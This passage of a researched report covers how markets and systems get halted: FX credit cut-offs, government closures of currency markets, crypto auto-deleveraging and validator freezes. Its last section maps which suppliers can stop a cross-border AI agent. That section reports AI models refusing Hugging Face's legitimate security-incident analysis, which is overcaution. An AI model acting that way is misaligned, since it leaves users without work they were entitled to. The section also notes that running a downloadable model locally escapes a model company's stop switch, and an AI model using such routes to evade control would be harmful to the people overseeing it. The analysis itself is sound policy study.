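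After the franc shock left some brokers with large unpaid debts, banks widely cut off credit or tightened its terms, though over weeks and months. Within eight days, Bank of America Merrill Lynch told certain clients that it could no longer do business with them, according to a source in Siddiqui (2015), *Shockwaves of CHF Crisis Impact Foreign Exchange Prime Brokers*. FX Markets' *Prime brokers raise capital requirements* reported that one American fund had learned that Citi now wanted clients to have a balance sheet of at least $25 million, and that Deutsche Bank wanted almost double that. By July, Citi had raised its fees by as much as 25%, according to Mizrahi (2015), *More FX Banks Increase Prime Brokerage Terms, Hurting Smaller Clients*.

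Trading through prime brokers fell 22%, from $1.13 trillion a day in April 2013 to $0.89 trillion in April 2016, while the whole market shrank by 5%. The shock was probably not the only reason, because some banks had been leaving the business for years. Finance Magnates' *Banks Keep Tightening FXPB Offering as Risk Profiling Takes Centre Stage* put the average number of prime brokers per client at 2.7, down from 4.8 at the 2010 peak. Trading through prime brokers has more than doubled since 2016.

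Many of the smaller traders came back through "prime-of-prime" brokers, firms that are themselves clients of a prime broker and pass its services on to their own customers. The prime broker can cut off one of these firms and all its customers together, but it needs the firm's help to stop just one customer. Risk.net's *Prime of primes reduce reliance on prime brokers* reported that some of these firms lost their own prime brokers after the shock and looked into raising capital to trade directly with banks. Lambert wrote in 2025 that the prime-of-prime model had mostly moved the problem further from regulators' view.

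### What the Global FX Division proposed in 2026

By August 2026 the Global FX Division was concerned with a different fault, in which a client cannot trade even though its prime broker would allow the trade. The cause is trade compression. Banks replace trades that offset each other with fewer, smaller ones to reduce the capital they must hold. Suppose a client has a $100 million limit and a trade that uses $60 million of it, and the prime broker and dealer then eliminate that trade through compression. The prime broker may treat the full limit as available again while the dealer still counts $60 million as used, so the dealer would refuse a new $50 million trade that the prime broker would accept.

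GFXD recommended that banks include prime-brokerage trades in compression where their credit policies and systems allow. It also recommended that prime brokers tell dealers and clients as soon as possible how compression has changed the use of a limit, and that all of them use real-time credit monitoring where it is available. These voluntary recommendations are meant to let clients trade more efficiently, not to stop them in an emergency. The notices that set each client's limits are still largely on paper.

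GFXD's paper also suggests that the industry consider a central credit utility, which would collect information from each bank and help allocate credit across the market. If the banks agreed, the utility might be able to stop a client at both of its prime brokers at once, although GFXD does not propose that use. GFXD left the utility's feasibility for further study. It noted that the industry has struggled to set up shared utilities other than CLS, because banks have to agree on a provider and commercial terms while their regulators in different countries set different requirements.

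## Closing a currency market by government order

A government can forbid everyone on its territory to trade currencies, whereas a prime broker can stop only its own clients and does so mainly to protect itself. European governments closed their currency markets several times in the era of fixed exchange rates. Most domestic banks stopped dealing during these closures, but people abroad kept trading the same currencies, usually in small amounts and at erratic prices.

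### The legal powers

British ministers have the most direct power to close a currency market. Section 2 of the *Banking and Financial Dealings Act 1971* lets the Treasury order that "no person" deal in foreign currency on a specified day, if it thinks this necessary or expedient in the national interest. The Treasury can limit the order to certain currencies, allow exceptions, and present the order to Parliament after making it. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly breaks it risks two years in prison.

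The government wanted this power because the older method was clumsy. According to Hansard (1971), the Treasury minister Terence Higgins told MPs that the previous government had closed the banks in 1967 and 1968 by declaring special bank holidays. This caused confusion over holiday pay and even parking meters. At first the Act covered only authorised currency dealers, but *Part X Miscellaneous and Supplementary* of the Finance Act 1981 extended it to everyone. The Act does not apply automatically outside the United Kingdom. Jersey, a British dependency with its own legislature, had to pass the *Banking and Financial Dealings (Jersey) Law 1973* to give Treasury orders effect on the island.

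The American power applies more widely but has more conditions. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, reproduced in OFAC's *International Emergency Economic Powers*, the President may prohibit "any transactions in foreign exchange" by anyone subject to US jurisdiction. The President must first declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad, and must then report to Congress immediately.

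The Act also covers bank payments in which a foreigner has an interest. This power could matter more than a ban on trading, because most currency trades involve the dollar and large dollar payments generally pass through banks in the United States. Two banks in Singapore could still agree to exchange dollars for yen, but they might be unable to deliver the dollars. Blocking payments on trades already made would recreate the danger of the Herstatt closure in 1974.

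The nearest equivalent in the European Union is Article 66 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It lets member governments restrict capital movements to or from countries outside the EU for up to six months if those movements threaten serious difficulties for the monetary union. The governments need a proposal from the European Commission and must consult the European Central Bank, so the procedure is poorly suited to a crisis that lasts minutes.

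Financial regulators can act with fewer formalities, but mainly over derivatives. In the EU, Article 69 of MiFID II, the main law on securities markets, lets national regulators suspend trading in a financial instrument. In the United States, section 8a(9) of the Commodity Exchange Act lets the CFTC direct a futures exchange such as CME to take emergency action. The CFTC's rules largely exclude spot trading between banks, but the agency supervises retail currency brokers, as it did FXCM.

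An ordinary spot currency trade is not a financial instrument under British or EU law. The UK regulator, the FCA, explains the boundary in *Q27. Where do we find a list of financial instruments?* A contract to exchange two major currencies is outside the definition if it provides for delivery within two trading days. For other currencies, the limit is longer if the market normally takes longer to deliver. Some forwards are also exempt, if a company uses them to pay for particular goods and does not trade them on a venue. Currency options and swaps count as financial instruments however short they are, as do contracts for difference, the bets on price changes that many retail brokers sell.

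A regulator that suspended every currency derivative would leave spot trading, just under a third of the market, legally open, though spot dealers would no longer have futures prices. It could also restrict the banks and brokers it licenses, but only firm by firm.

### August 1971

Under the fixed exchange rates of the time, each central bank promised to hold its currency within narrow limits against the dollar. When traders expected the German mark to rise, they sold dollars to the Bundesbank, West Germany's central bank, which had to buy them at the old price. The Swiss National Bank was in a similar position before January 2015. Closing the market let a central bank stop buying before anyone had decided on a new price.

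Germany's currency market depended heavily on the Bundesbank in May 1971. According to Coombs (1971), in *Treasury and Federal Reserve Foreign Exchange Operations*, the Bundesbank bought $1 billion in the first forty minutes of trading on 5 May and then stopped. German banks were still free to trade, but trading in Frankfurt virtually ceased for the rest of the week. In New York, the mark rose about 1.6% above its old ceiling.

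On Sunday 15 August, President Nixon suspended the conversion of dollars into gold. The main European governments kept their currency markets closed from 16 to 20 August while they tried to agree on a response. Britain forbade its banks to deal in foreign exchange and extended the ban each day, although it let them lend foreign currency to residents who had to make payments abroad. Sterling still traded thinly in New York and on the Continent, and its price swung widely. The Dutch guilder reached 5.3% above its old ceiling in New York. Swiss banks kept dealing with each other for immediate needs.

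Japan kept buying dollars at the yen's ceiling. By the end of August its reserves had grown by $4.4 billion, and when it stopped defending the ceiling on 28 August, the yen immediately rose 4.7%. The European closure left sellers of dollars with fewer alternatives in the first week, but they would probably have gone to Tokyo anyway, because the Bank of Japan was offering a price that few people expected to last.

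The European governments failed to agree, and on 23 August they reopened their markets separately. All except France stopped defending their old ceilings. France defended its ceiling only for trade and related payments, and let the franc float for most other purposes. The Swiss market stayed "officially closed", but only the Swiss National Bank stopped trading, and commercial banks traded freely. The closure had delayed the rise of sterling and the mark by a week. By 26 August sterling was 2.5% above its old ceiling, and by early October the mark was 9.5% above its own.

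### March 1973

Several currency markets closed briefly in February 1973, around the time the United States devalued the dollar by 10%. The joint closure in March lasted longer than the one in August 1971 and ended in an agreement. On Thursday 1 March, traders sold more than $3.6 billion to European central banks (Coombs 1973, *Treasury and Federal Reserve Foreign Exchange Operations*). That night the European authorities closed their markets until further notice, and Japan followed the next day. The European markets formally reopened on 19 March, after 11 weekdays.

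"Closed" meant different things in different places:

| Market | What the authorities did | What still traded |
|---|---|---|
| London | Closed the market formally but permitted normal trading | Sterling, much as usual |
| Paris | Closed the market officially | Francs, in exceedingly thin trading and at more than 2% above the old ceiling |
| Amsterdam | Closed the market officially | Guilders, with wide price swings on very small trades |
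| Tokyo | Closed the market | Nothing between banks |

The British authorities had less reason to stop trading, because sterling had floated since June 1972 and the Bank of England had no fixed price to defend.

On 11 March, West Germany, France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Denmark agreed to keep their currencies within a band of 2.25% against each other and let them float together against the dollar. Norway and Sweden joined later. Britain, Italy, Switzerland and Japan each floated separately. "You've only got half of them together," the deputy US treasury secretary, William Simon, told Henry Kissinger in a telephone call quoted in the State Department's *Editorial Note*.

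Ministers set a date for reopening the market. The European Community's Council said in a statement, archived by CVCE (2002), that the technical details would be ready for 19 March. On 16 March, finance ministers from the Group of Ten large economies met in Paris and agreed that central banks might buy or sell currencies to keep trading orderly.

The reopening was quiet, and the dollar strengthened unsteadily over the next six weeks. It is hard to say how much of this calm came from the closure, because rates against the dollar now floated, governments had tightened their controls on money from abroad, and most traders had already bought the marks they needed. The closure did give ministers time to replace promises that their central banks could no longer keep.

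A government that controls who may hold foreign money can keep a currency market shut for years. London's currency market closed in 1939 and did not reopen until 17 December 1951, according to *The Reopening of the London Foreign Exchange Market*.

### Russia from February 2022

Russia restricted currency trading in 2022 without closing the market. After it invaded Ukraine on 24 February, sanctions cut its central bank off from a large part of its reserves, which the bank would normally have sold to support the rouble. From 28 February, exporters had to sell 80% of their foreign earnings for roubles, according to Rosbank's *Café et Croissant* (2022). The central bank also limited transfers abroad. *Russia imposes currency controls to deal with the ruble's collapse* (2022), from the Bank of Finland research institute BOFIT, concluded that the rouble was no longer fully convertible.

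Rouble trading split into an onshore market in Russia and an offshore one abroad. FX Markets' *Russian ruble trading steps back in time* reported that many prime brokers had cut off credit to hedge funds that wanted to trade roubles. The Moscow Exchange's share of rouble trading rose from an estimated 30% before the invasion to nearly all of it. Trading in Russia was also unusually thin, so the rise mostly reflected how little trading remained abroad.

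For a time the two markets had very different prices. A Bloomberg report from March, reproduced by Energy Bulletin, put the dollar at 108 roubles in Moscow on a Wednesday and about 95 abroad the next morning. Normally, traders would buy dollars abroad for 95 roubles and sell them in Moscow for 108 until the gap closed, but few had the credit or legal freedom to do so. The available profit was smaller than the 12% gap, because the prices came from different days and the offshore spread was more than 10%. Bloomberg suggested that a spread so wide might mean nobody was trading roubles abroad.

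Later that month the prices were much closer. *Rouble hovers near 104 vs dollar*, a market report published shortly before 24 March, gives same-day closing prices of 97.74 roubles per dollar in Moscow and 96.5 on EBS, a difference of 1.3%. These are only two snapshots, but they suggest the gap was past its widest.

Inside Russia, the early-March shortage of foreign currency had also eased by the end of the month, according to the Bank of Russia's *Banking Sector Liquidity and Financial Markets* (2022). The Bank of Russia later reported (2022) that the rouble had returned in April to its November 2021 level. The gap between the largest banks' buying and selling prices for dollars narrowed from about 30 roubles to 10.

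This recovery is weak evidence of renewed confidence, because exporters had to buy roubles and foreign investors could not take their money out. Even after the ban on foreigners selling Russian shares ended on 1 April, capital controls kept the proceeds in the country, according to BOFIT's *Russian markets supported by administrative measures* (2022).

### Trading a currency outside its own country

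Two banks in London can trade the rouble's price without using roubles or a Russian bank. In a non-deliverable forward, they agree on an exchange rate for a future date. On that date, they compare the agreed rate with a published rate, and one bank pays the other the difference in dollars.

Suppose a fund agrees to buy $1 million at 80 roubles per dollar, and the published rate on the agreed day is 100. The fund would have paid 80 million roubles for dollars now worth 100 million, so it gains 20 million roubles. The other party pays the fund that amount in dollars, which is $200,000. An order closing the Moscow market would not forbid the contract or stop that payment.

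The contract still needs a published rate, which usually comes from the currency's home market. If that market closes or splits from the offshore market, the parties may disagree about which rate is fair. If the fund had agreed to buy its dollars at 100 roubles each, it would gain about $74,000 at a published rate of 108 and lose about $53,000 at a rate of 95.

Some standard contracts let the parties postpone settlement if onshore and offshore rates move too far apart. FX Markets' *Ruble fixing conundrum sparks new debate on pricing benchmarks* reported that standard rouble contracts had no such clause. The industry had removed the clause from the Argentine peso contract after a dispute over how to apply it when Argentina imposed currency controls.

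Trading in rouble non-deliverable forwards fell from $15.5 billion in the week ending 13 February 2022 to $4.2 billion in the week ending 13 March. Russia had no power to ban these trades between foreigners, so sanctions, lost credit and doubts about the published rate probably caused most of the fall. An offshore market can survive a national closure but may shrink if foreign banks withdraw.

### Payments that fall due during a closure

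A closure can also delay payment on trades made earlier. Under the British Act, someone who cannot meet an obligation because of an order may meet it as soon as practicable afterwards. Under the American Act, obeying an order discharges the obligation to the extent that the order requires. Neither provision compensates the other party for the delay.

Even a one-day delay can matter, because the price of a forward depends on its payment date. Suppose a bank must deliver $10 million to a client on a Monday in return for Swiss francs, and dollars earn 4% a year while francs earn nothing. The authorities unexpectedly declare that Monday a holiday, and both payments move to Tuesday. The bank keeps the dollars for another day and earns about $1,100 at the client's expense. If the payments had moved from 2 to 19 March, as they might have in 1973, the bank would have gained about $19,000.

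In March 2026, the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), which writes standard contracts for derivatives, published new rules for this problem that will take effect on 22 November 2027. ISDA now calls these interruptions "Calendar Adjustment Events" instead of "unscheduled holidays". The Swiss FX Committee, which first raised the issue, noted in its May 2026 meeting that the parties to a forward will be able to cancel the effect of the delay with an offsetting trade or a fee. The rules should work well for a surprise holiday, but a fee would not give a client the dollars it needed that Monday to pay someone else.

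### Why central banks usually leave the market open

Less than four months after the March 1973 closure ended, currency trading was in trouble again, but this time central banks left the markets open. On 6 July, the spread between buying and selling prices for marks widened to almost 1%, and several New York banks refused to deal in marks. Fritz Leutwiler of the SNB called the currency market "completely out of control".

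Central bankers met in Basel that weekend. On 10 July the Federal Reserve announced that it had enlarged its swap lines from $11.7 billion to nearly $18 billion. These lines let it borrow other currencies from foreign central banks. By then, rumours of massive intervention had lifted the dollar about 7% against the mark. The Federal Reserve sold only $273 million of European currencies in the rest of July, and the Bundesbank bought a little over $300 million. The dollar lost some of its gain when the intervention proved smaller than traders had hoped, but it recovered strongly in early August, helped by easier credit in Germany and better US trade figures.

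Central banks no longer had to buy dollars at a price they had promised to defend, so the main reason for closing the market had gone. Intervention also suits a market that crosses borders. A ban applies only to people within a government's jurisdiction, but a central bank's purchases of dollars in New York can raise the price elsewhere, because traders buy dollars where they are cheap and sell them where they are expensive. Intervention can also work as a signal, as the SNB's return to the market may have done in 2015. Importers can keep paying their suppliers during an intervention, without an exception like the one Britain needed in 1971.

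A central bank can create as much of its own currency as it needs to push the price down, but to push the price up, it has to sell foreign money that it holds or can borrow. Russia's central bank lost access to much of its foreign money in 2022, which helps explain why it turned to controls.

Currency intervention has become less common since 1995, according to Diplomatic Courier's *Fifty Years of Floating Currencies*. The article calls the G7's joint action to weaken the yen after Japan's 2011 earthquake the last major intervention by developed countries to lower a currency's value, but this omits the Swiss National Bank's large purchases of euros between 2011 and 2015. In 2013 the G7 governments promised not to weaken their currencies to gain a competitive advantage.

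### Whether governments could repeat the March 1973 closure

The foreign exchange market is now far larger. At today's rate of turnover, the $3.6 billion that central banks had to buy on 1 March 1973 would change hands in about half a minute, or about four minutes if roughly adjusted for inflation. This is only a guide to scale, since the 1973 figure counts only sales to central banks and today's counts all trading.

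Orders can also move faster than in 1973, when traders looking for an open market relied largely on the telephone. Many now use liquidity aggregators, which the BIS describes as tools that bring many venues and dealers together. If London closed and Singapore stayed open, these programs could redirect orders almost immediately.

Electronic trading would make part of a closure easier, because a large bank can switch off its pricing programs in several cities at once. A US order could also reach American banks' branches abroad. If authorities in Britain, the US, Singapore, Hong Kong, the euro area and Japan acted together, they could probably stop most large dealers from trading. Some trading would continue elsewhere, and very small trades could still move the price sharply, as they did with the guilder in 1973.

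FX swaps, the largest part of the market, would be the greatest obstacle to a long closure. Banks and investors use them to borrow dollars for short periods, and often have to replace them when they expire. If the market closed for 11 weekdays, some of these borrowers would struggle to get the dollars they owed. Governments could exempt swaps, but each swap begins with an exchange of currencies, so dealers would still need an exchange rate.

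A closure of a day or two is more plausible, especially next to a weekend. Nixon's announcement in August 1971 and the European agreement of 11 March 1973 both came on a Sunday. To extend the market's usual weekend break, governments would have to agree by Sunday evening London time, and the countries whose markets open first on Monday would have to join in.

A closure by government order would be much too slow for a crash like sterling's in October 2016.

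## Cryptocurrency markets: exchange pauses and stopped blockchains

Cryptocurrency markets lack the weekend break that helped governments close currency markets in 1971 and 1973. Bitcoin, ether and thousands of other coins trade at all hours on competing exchanges in many countries, and nobody can halt trading on all of those exchanges. Software does much of the trading, and it also sells customers' positions when their money runs out. But each coin moves on a blockchain, a shared record of ownership that many separate computers keep, and the people who run those computers have stopped a whole network by agreement several times.

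### The crash of 10 October 2025

Perpetual futures, contracts that follow a coin's price and never expire, are traded more than the coins themselves. *Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025) puts their 2024 volume at more than $60 trillion. Some exchanges let customers hold positions up to 125 times as large as their deposits. When losses use up most of a deposit, the exchange's software closes the position, which traders call liquidation. Liquidations can push a falling price down further, as stop-loss orders did in the franc and sterling crashes.

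On 10 October 2025 the US government announced unexpected tariffs on Chinese imports. Bitcoin fell 18% from its record high, and exchanges liquidated more than $19 billion of positions within 24 hours, according to *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026). The data company CoinGecko counted $6.93 billion of liquidations in the 40 minutes from 20:50 UTC, including $3.21 billion in one minute at 21:15.

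The price gave little warning of the crash. *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) tested whether each price movement increasingly resembled the one before, a common statistical sign of an approaching collapse. Only four of the 39 versions of the test found a significant rise in this resemblance. A rule that paused trading before the crash would have needed some other signal.

The totals are uncertain. CoinGlass, another data company, counted $19.3 billion in liquidations, affecting nearly 1.7 million traders, according to CoinGape's *Binance to Compensate Users After Ethena’s USDe Depeg During Crypto Market Crash*. CoinGecko describes its $6.93 billion as about 70% of all liquidations, but it is 36% of CoinGlass's total. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026) notes that its trade log marks each liquidation on both sides of the trade, so a simple sum counts it twice. The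 liquidation totals measure the size of the positions, not the traders' losses. At ten times leverage, deposits of $1.9 billion would support $19 billion of positions.

*Where does the criticality live?* found just $1.05 billion of liquidated bets on rising prices in its own sample, though that was eight times the previous day's figure. The value of outstanding contracts in the sample, which can be measured without counting liquidations, fell by almost a quarter during the crash. This also points to a very large wave of closures.

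### How auto-deleveraging works

A sudden fall can leave an exchange short of money, because it may not find a buyer for a losing customer's position before the customer's deposit runs out. Suppose one customer deposits $1,000 and bets that 100 coins will rise from $100 each, while another bets that the same number will fall. If the price suddenly drops to $88, the first customer has lost $1,200, $200 more than the deposit, but the exchange still owes the second customer $1,200.

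Exchanges keep insurance funds for such gaps. If the fund runs out, the exchange uses auto-deleveraging, in which its software closes profitable positions to cover other customers' losses. In this example, the exchange could close the second customer's position at $90, the price at which the first customer's deposit ran out. The second customer would then make $1,000 instead of $1,200, and the $200 difference would cover the gap.

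The exchange Huobi introduced auto-deleveraging in 2015. By 2016 its rival BitMEX was choosing whose position to close first by multiplying each trader's profit by their leverage. Under a simple version of this rule, a trader up 20% with ten times leverage has their position closed before one up 50% with twice leverage. Chitra estimates that exchanges using this ranking handle well over 95% of perpetual futures trading.

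Several exchanges used auto-deleveraging at the same time on 10 October. Hyperliquid, an exchange that runs partly on a blockchain, closed $2.1 billion of positions in 12 minutes. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) gives nearly the same total, $2.047 billion, and describes a burst between 21:16 and 21:21 UTC. Chitra estimates that Hyperliquid took between $45 million and $51.7 million more from profitable traders than it needed to cover the losses. By late November the value of contracts outstanding on Hyperliquid had fallen by nearly half, while Binance, the largest exchange, had recovered. Some traders blamed the auto-deleveraging, though customers may have had other reasons to leave.

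Auto-deleveraging keeps an exchange open and protects it from the kind of unpaid debts that nearly ruined FXCM after the franc shock. But a profitable position it closes may be half of a hedge. A fund that owns $10 million of ether and has bet the same amount on a fall is protected until the software closes the bet. The fund is then exposed to the crash, and if it sells its ether, the price falls further. The law firm Seward & Kissel warns that the rest of such a portfolio may then face liquidation too. Clearing houses, which stand behind trades in traditional futures, can also share out losses, but Chitra notes that people generally make those decisions and that the losses fall on the clearing house's members rather than on small traders.

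### One token at two prices

That evening, USDe, a token designed to be worth $1, fell to about $0.65 on Binance but stayed within 0.3% of $1 on Curve and Uniswap, two venues that run as software on blockchains. The gap hurt customers who had used USDe as security for their positions. If an exchange counts $100,000 of USDe as only $65,000, it may liquidate a customer whose tokens would still sell for nearly full value elsewhere. The gap suggests that traders couldn't move money or tokens between the venues fast enough to close it.

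Star Xu, the head of the rival exchange OKX, blamed Binance for the severity of the crash. Binance had offered 12% interest on USDe, and Xu said this encouraged customers to borrow against the token and buy more of it. Binance replied that the market had crashed before the token did. Binance acknowledged in its *Statement on Recent Market Volatility and Latest Developments in User Protection Measures* that some parts of its platform failed briefly after 21:18 UTC. It compensated customers for falls in USDe and two other tokens between 21:36 and 22:16.

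If these times are right, the worst minute of liquidations came before both the technical failures and the fall in USDe, which supports Binance's account of what started the crash. The timing does not resolve Xu's complaint about the borrowing that had built up beforehand, or show whether Binance's troubles made the later losses worse. Binance paid about $283 million in compensation over the three tokens, according to The Block's *Binance pays $283 million in compensation following Friday's depegs, covering user losses* (2025). It offered around $600 million in total, according to Bloomberg Government's *Binance Founder Zhao Denies Crypto Market Crash Accusations* (2026).

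A pause can trap an exchange's customers, as FXCM's halt did in 2015. After thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance on 29 October 2026, the exchange announced in its *Security Incident Update* that it had suspended deposits and withdrawals. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026) reports that customers who had borrowed to trade could not add money to protect their positions, and that Binance liquidated those positions anyway.

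### How validators stop a blockchain

No one owns a public blockchain, but it works only while enough of its validators, the operators who confirm transactions, agree on what to add to the record. On many networks, a validator's voting power depends on its stake, the coins that it and its supporters have locked up. Sui, for example, needs validators with more than two thirds of the stake to approve a transaction, so validators with just over one third can block a transaction for everybody. Currency dealers with a third of their market don't have this power, because their clients can trade elsewhere.

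### BNB Chain, October 2022

BNB Chain, a network closely linked to Binance, stopped on 6 October 2022. An attacker had used a forged proof to make a bridge, a system for moving coins between blockchains, release 2 million BNB coins, worth roughly $570 million according to CoinDesk (2022). Binance's chief executive, Changpeng Zhao, said "we have asked all validators to temporarily suspend" the chain, Fortune (2022) reported.

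The network had 44 validators in different time zones, 26 of them active. The day after the attack, BNB Chain (2022) said that it had stopped the attack by contacting validators "one by one" and that this had delayed the closure, but it did not say by how long. The network restarted at about 06:40 UTC on 7 October, after validators adopted an update that froze the attacker's accounts, according to Cryptonewz's *BNB Smart Chain Resumes Operations After $100M Exploit* (2022).

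BNB Chain first estimated that $70 million to $80 million had left the network. In a later study, described in DailyCoin's *16 Major Blockchains Can Freeze User Funds*, the exchange Bybit put the loss at $100 million to $110 million. Even if the higher figure is right, the validators kept about four fifths of the coins from leaving the network by stopping everyone's transactions, including those of people who had nothing to do with the bridge.

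The successful halt embarrassed BNB Chain, which had advertised itself as decentralised. Blockworks' *Binance’s Crypto Dips on Heels of Confirmed Exploit on BNB Chain* argued that the halt called this description into question, given the small number of active validators. BNB Chain conceded that decentralised chains "are not designed to be stopped" and promised to add more validators, which would presumably slow any future halt because more validators would have to be contacted.

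### Sui, May 2025

On 22 May 2025 an attacker exploited faulty code to take about $223 million from Cetus, the largest exchange on the Sui network. Cetus disabled its main trading pools within 30 minutes, but the attacker had already taken the money. Within 80 minutes of the start of the attack, Sui's validators began voting to refuse transactions from the attacker's accounts. This froze about $162 million once validators with more than 33% of the stake had joined, according to The Block's *Sui DEX Cetus says overlooked flaw in open-source library*. The attacker had already moved about $60 million more to Ethereum, a separate blockchain where Sui's validators have no power.

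Sui had 113 or 114 validators, depending on the source, more than four times as many as BNB Chain had active. They could still act quickly because their software already included a "deny list" of accounts to refuse, and each operator only had to change a settings file. Blockworks reported that they coordinated with the Sui Foundation, which supports the network, and needed neither a formal vote nor a software upgrade. A commentator quoted by wublock, in *How Did Sui Freeze $160M from a Hacker?*, thought calling 113 operators one by one would have taken too long. The list also made the stop much narrower than BNB Chain's, since everyone except the attacker could keep using the network.

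Returning the money took longer and did involve a formal vote. Cetus asked the validators to approve an upgrade that would move the frozen coins without the attacker's signature. According to the Sui Foundation, validators with 90.9% of the stake voted in favour, and the Foundation's own stake did not count. The upgrade allowed only two special transactions, which would send the money to a wallet that needed four of six keys. Cetus, the Foundation and an auditing firm would each hold two keys. The vote ended on 29 May, a week after the theft.

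Critics objected to the freeze more than to the vote. Justin Bons, an investor, accused the validators of "colluding to CENSOR" the attacker and said the founders owned most of the coins, according to The Block's *Cetus offers $6 million white hat deal to recover stolen ETH*. Supporters called the deny list an "emergency brake". The research firm Four Pillars defended the freeze but wanted the network to set rules in advance for when it would intervene. It asked whether a $20 theft should qualify. Without such rules, every future victim can demand the same help, and the validators must decide each case under pressure.

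### Why these networks could stop

Both networks had few enough operators for one organisation to reach them, and it already had contacts with them before the emergency. A network is even easier to stop when one company controls many of its validators. Cronos, a network linked to the exchange Crypto.com, stopped for almost 24 hours in August 2026 after an attacker borrowed more than $75 million against nearly worthless coins. White reports in *Crypto.com-affiliated Cronos blockchain halted after Tectonic theft* that only about $6 million left the network. The operators also rolled the record back to before the attack, which undid other people's later transactions.

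The validators also stood to lose from the thefts. They had locked up the network's own coins, and several tokens on Sui plunged in price during the attack. But a large enough loss can drive validators away. When the Terra network collapsed in 2022, some of its validators quit because they thought the risk was too great, according to an interview in *The Impact of Blockchain Governance on Network Scaling* (2026). The interviewee said the foundation behind Terra, which normally let validators decide, became much more forceful in the emergency.

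Finally, the reason to halt was obvious, since anyone can see coins move on a public blockchain and few people would defend the thief's right to them. The October 2025 crash involved no thief, and traders who had bet on a fall were entitled to their profits. To halt together, exchanges would have had to agree that the price itself was wrong.

Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, looked at 52 emergency interventions with verified timing. Small groups holding special keys typically contained an attack in about 30 minutes. Appointed councils took 60 to 90 minutes, and votes took days to weeks. The key holders were faster than the councils but had a lower average containment rate, 38% compared with 54%, though only nine of the cases involved councils. Stops aimed at particular accounts or functions did no worse than broad ones and were slightly faster.

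Bybit (2025) examined 166 blockchains and found that only 16 could freeze users' funds. Ethereum's community changed the blockchain's record after a theft in 2016, but Four Pillars notes that it has not intervened in the major thefts since.

The Binance theft of October 2026 shows how much this matters when the stolen money is spread over several networks. Companies that issue dollar tokens can freeze them in any account, and each acted by its own decision. Novaknown lists these freezes, using figures from the tracing firm TRM Labs:

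| Who acted | What they froze or recovered | Time after the main theft |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | $971 million of its dollar token, in its first large freeze | 37 minutes |
| Circle | $823 million of its dollar token | 40 minutes |
| Ripple | $40.5 million of its dollar token | 1 hour 37 minutes |
| World Liberty Financial | $27.8 million of its dollar token | 1 hour 46 minutes |
| Security council of Arbitrum, a network built on Ethereum | About $30 million of coins | 3 hours 44 minutes |

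The total frozen by Tether later reached nearly $1.57 billion, according to Reuters' *Binance freezes assets after $6.3 bil. heist, crypto industry's biggest* (2026), and Binance put all the frozen assets at about $3 billion. The thieves still held about $2.4 billion in bitcoin and ether, which have no issuer to freeze them. They had bought some of that ether with about $325 million of Tether's token, paying more than 10% above the market price.

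## Which parts of a cross-border AI agent can be stopped, and by whom

After the Binance theft, each company that issued a dollar token could freeze that token and nothing else. Similarly, a company that supplies one part of an AI agent can withhold only that part. But an agent usually needs several parts at once, so one company's refusal can stop it for a time.

### One agent in five places

Suppose a shopkeeper in Brazil asks an AI agent to buy second-hand phones for resale. A US company runs the model that chooses each step. The agent's program runs on rented computers in Ireland, buys through a seller's platform in Singapore and pays in dollars. One night the agent misreads the stock records and starts ordering a $200 phone every minute and emailing dozens of sellers to ask for more.

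The shopkeeper can cancel the task on her own, but orders that sellers have already accepted may still stand, and she may find it hard to revoke the agent's access. Users typically cannot see or revoke their agents' permissions, according to a brief from a council of the ACM, a society of computing professionals, reported in Compare the Cloud's *Autonomous AI agents are acting without legal accountability, ACM council warns*. Brazilian courts have authority over her, and the law firm Baker McKenzie expects courts and regulators generally to hold the people and companies behind an agent responsible for it.

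The model company can close her account. The program in Ireland would keep running, but it would have no model to choose its next step unless its developer had set up another company's model as a backup. The first company could also withdraw the model from all its customers, which would stop many agents that had done nothing wrong. That company has to obey US law, so a US order can affect users in any country. In June 2026, US export controls kept Fable 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, offline for 18 days, according to Tom's Hardware.

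In Ireland, the host can shut down or disconnect the rented computers. Irish and EU law apply to the host, but the shopkeeper could restart a saved copy of the program with a host elsewhere. Some software allows a narrower stop. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company's account.

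The platform in Singapore can suspend her account, even if it doesn't know she is using an agent. The agent could still buy phones on other sites. Singapore law applies to the platform, and the country's technology regulator has published a paper on civil liability for agents under that law. According to PPC Land, the paper makes no policy recommendations.

Finally, her bank can refuse the payments, which stops the purchases but not the emails. Brazilian authorities supervise the bank. US law would also apply if the dollars passed through an American bank. Large dollar payments generally do, but a $200 card payment may not.

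Traders can do without any one currency venue because they can use another. This agent's purchases need all of its parts, so any supplier can stop them until the shopkeeper finds a replacement. Suppose, for illustration, that replacing the model takes one minute, the host 15 minutes, the platform two hours and the bank three days. The model company acting alone would prevent one $200 order. The bank alone would stop purchases for three days, and so would all four suppliers acting together, if she replaced them all at the same time. The emails need neither the platform nor the bank, so a halt by all four would stop them for only 15 minutes.

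These times matter if the user wants the agent to continue, or if the agent can find new suppliers on its own. A shopkeeper whose agent is buying phones by mistake would not look for replacements.

### A model on the user's own computer

Some companies publish models as files that anyone can download. If the shopkeeper ran one on her own computer, the agent would need neither the US company nor the Irish host. The model's publisher would have no account to close and no way to recall her copy.

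Brazilian law would then cover both the user and the machine, so it would be simpler to decide whose authority applies. But if she refused to stop, the authorities would have to find and seize the computer, or have her internet provider disconnect it. The platform and the bank could still refuse her business, but that would not stop an agent that harmed people only through messages or break-ins, because it would need neither a platform nor a bank.

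The model company's switch can also stop legitimate users. In July 2026 Hugging Face, which stores and shares AI models and data, tried to use Anthropic's models to analyse a break-in. The models refused much of the work because the records contained real attack commands. Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it switched to GLM-5.2, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers. A criminal could escape a model company's control in the same way.

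### The Medicare portal in June 2026

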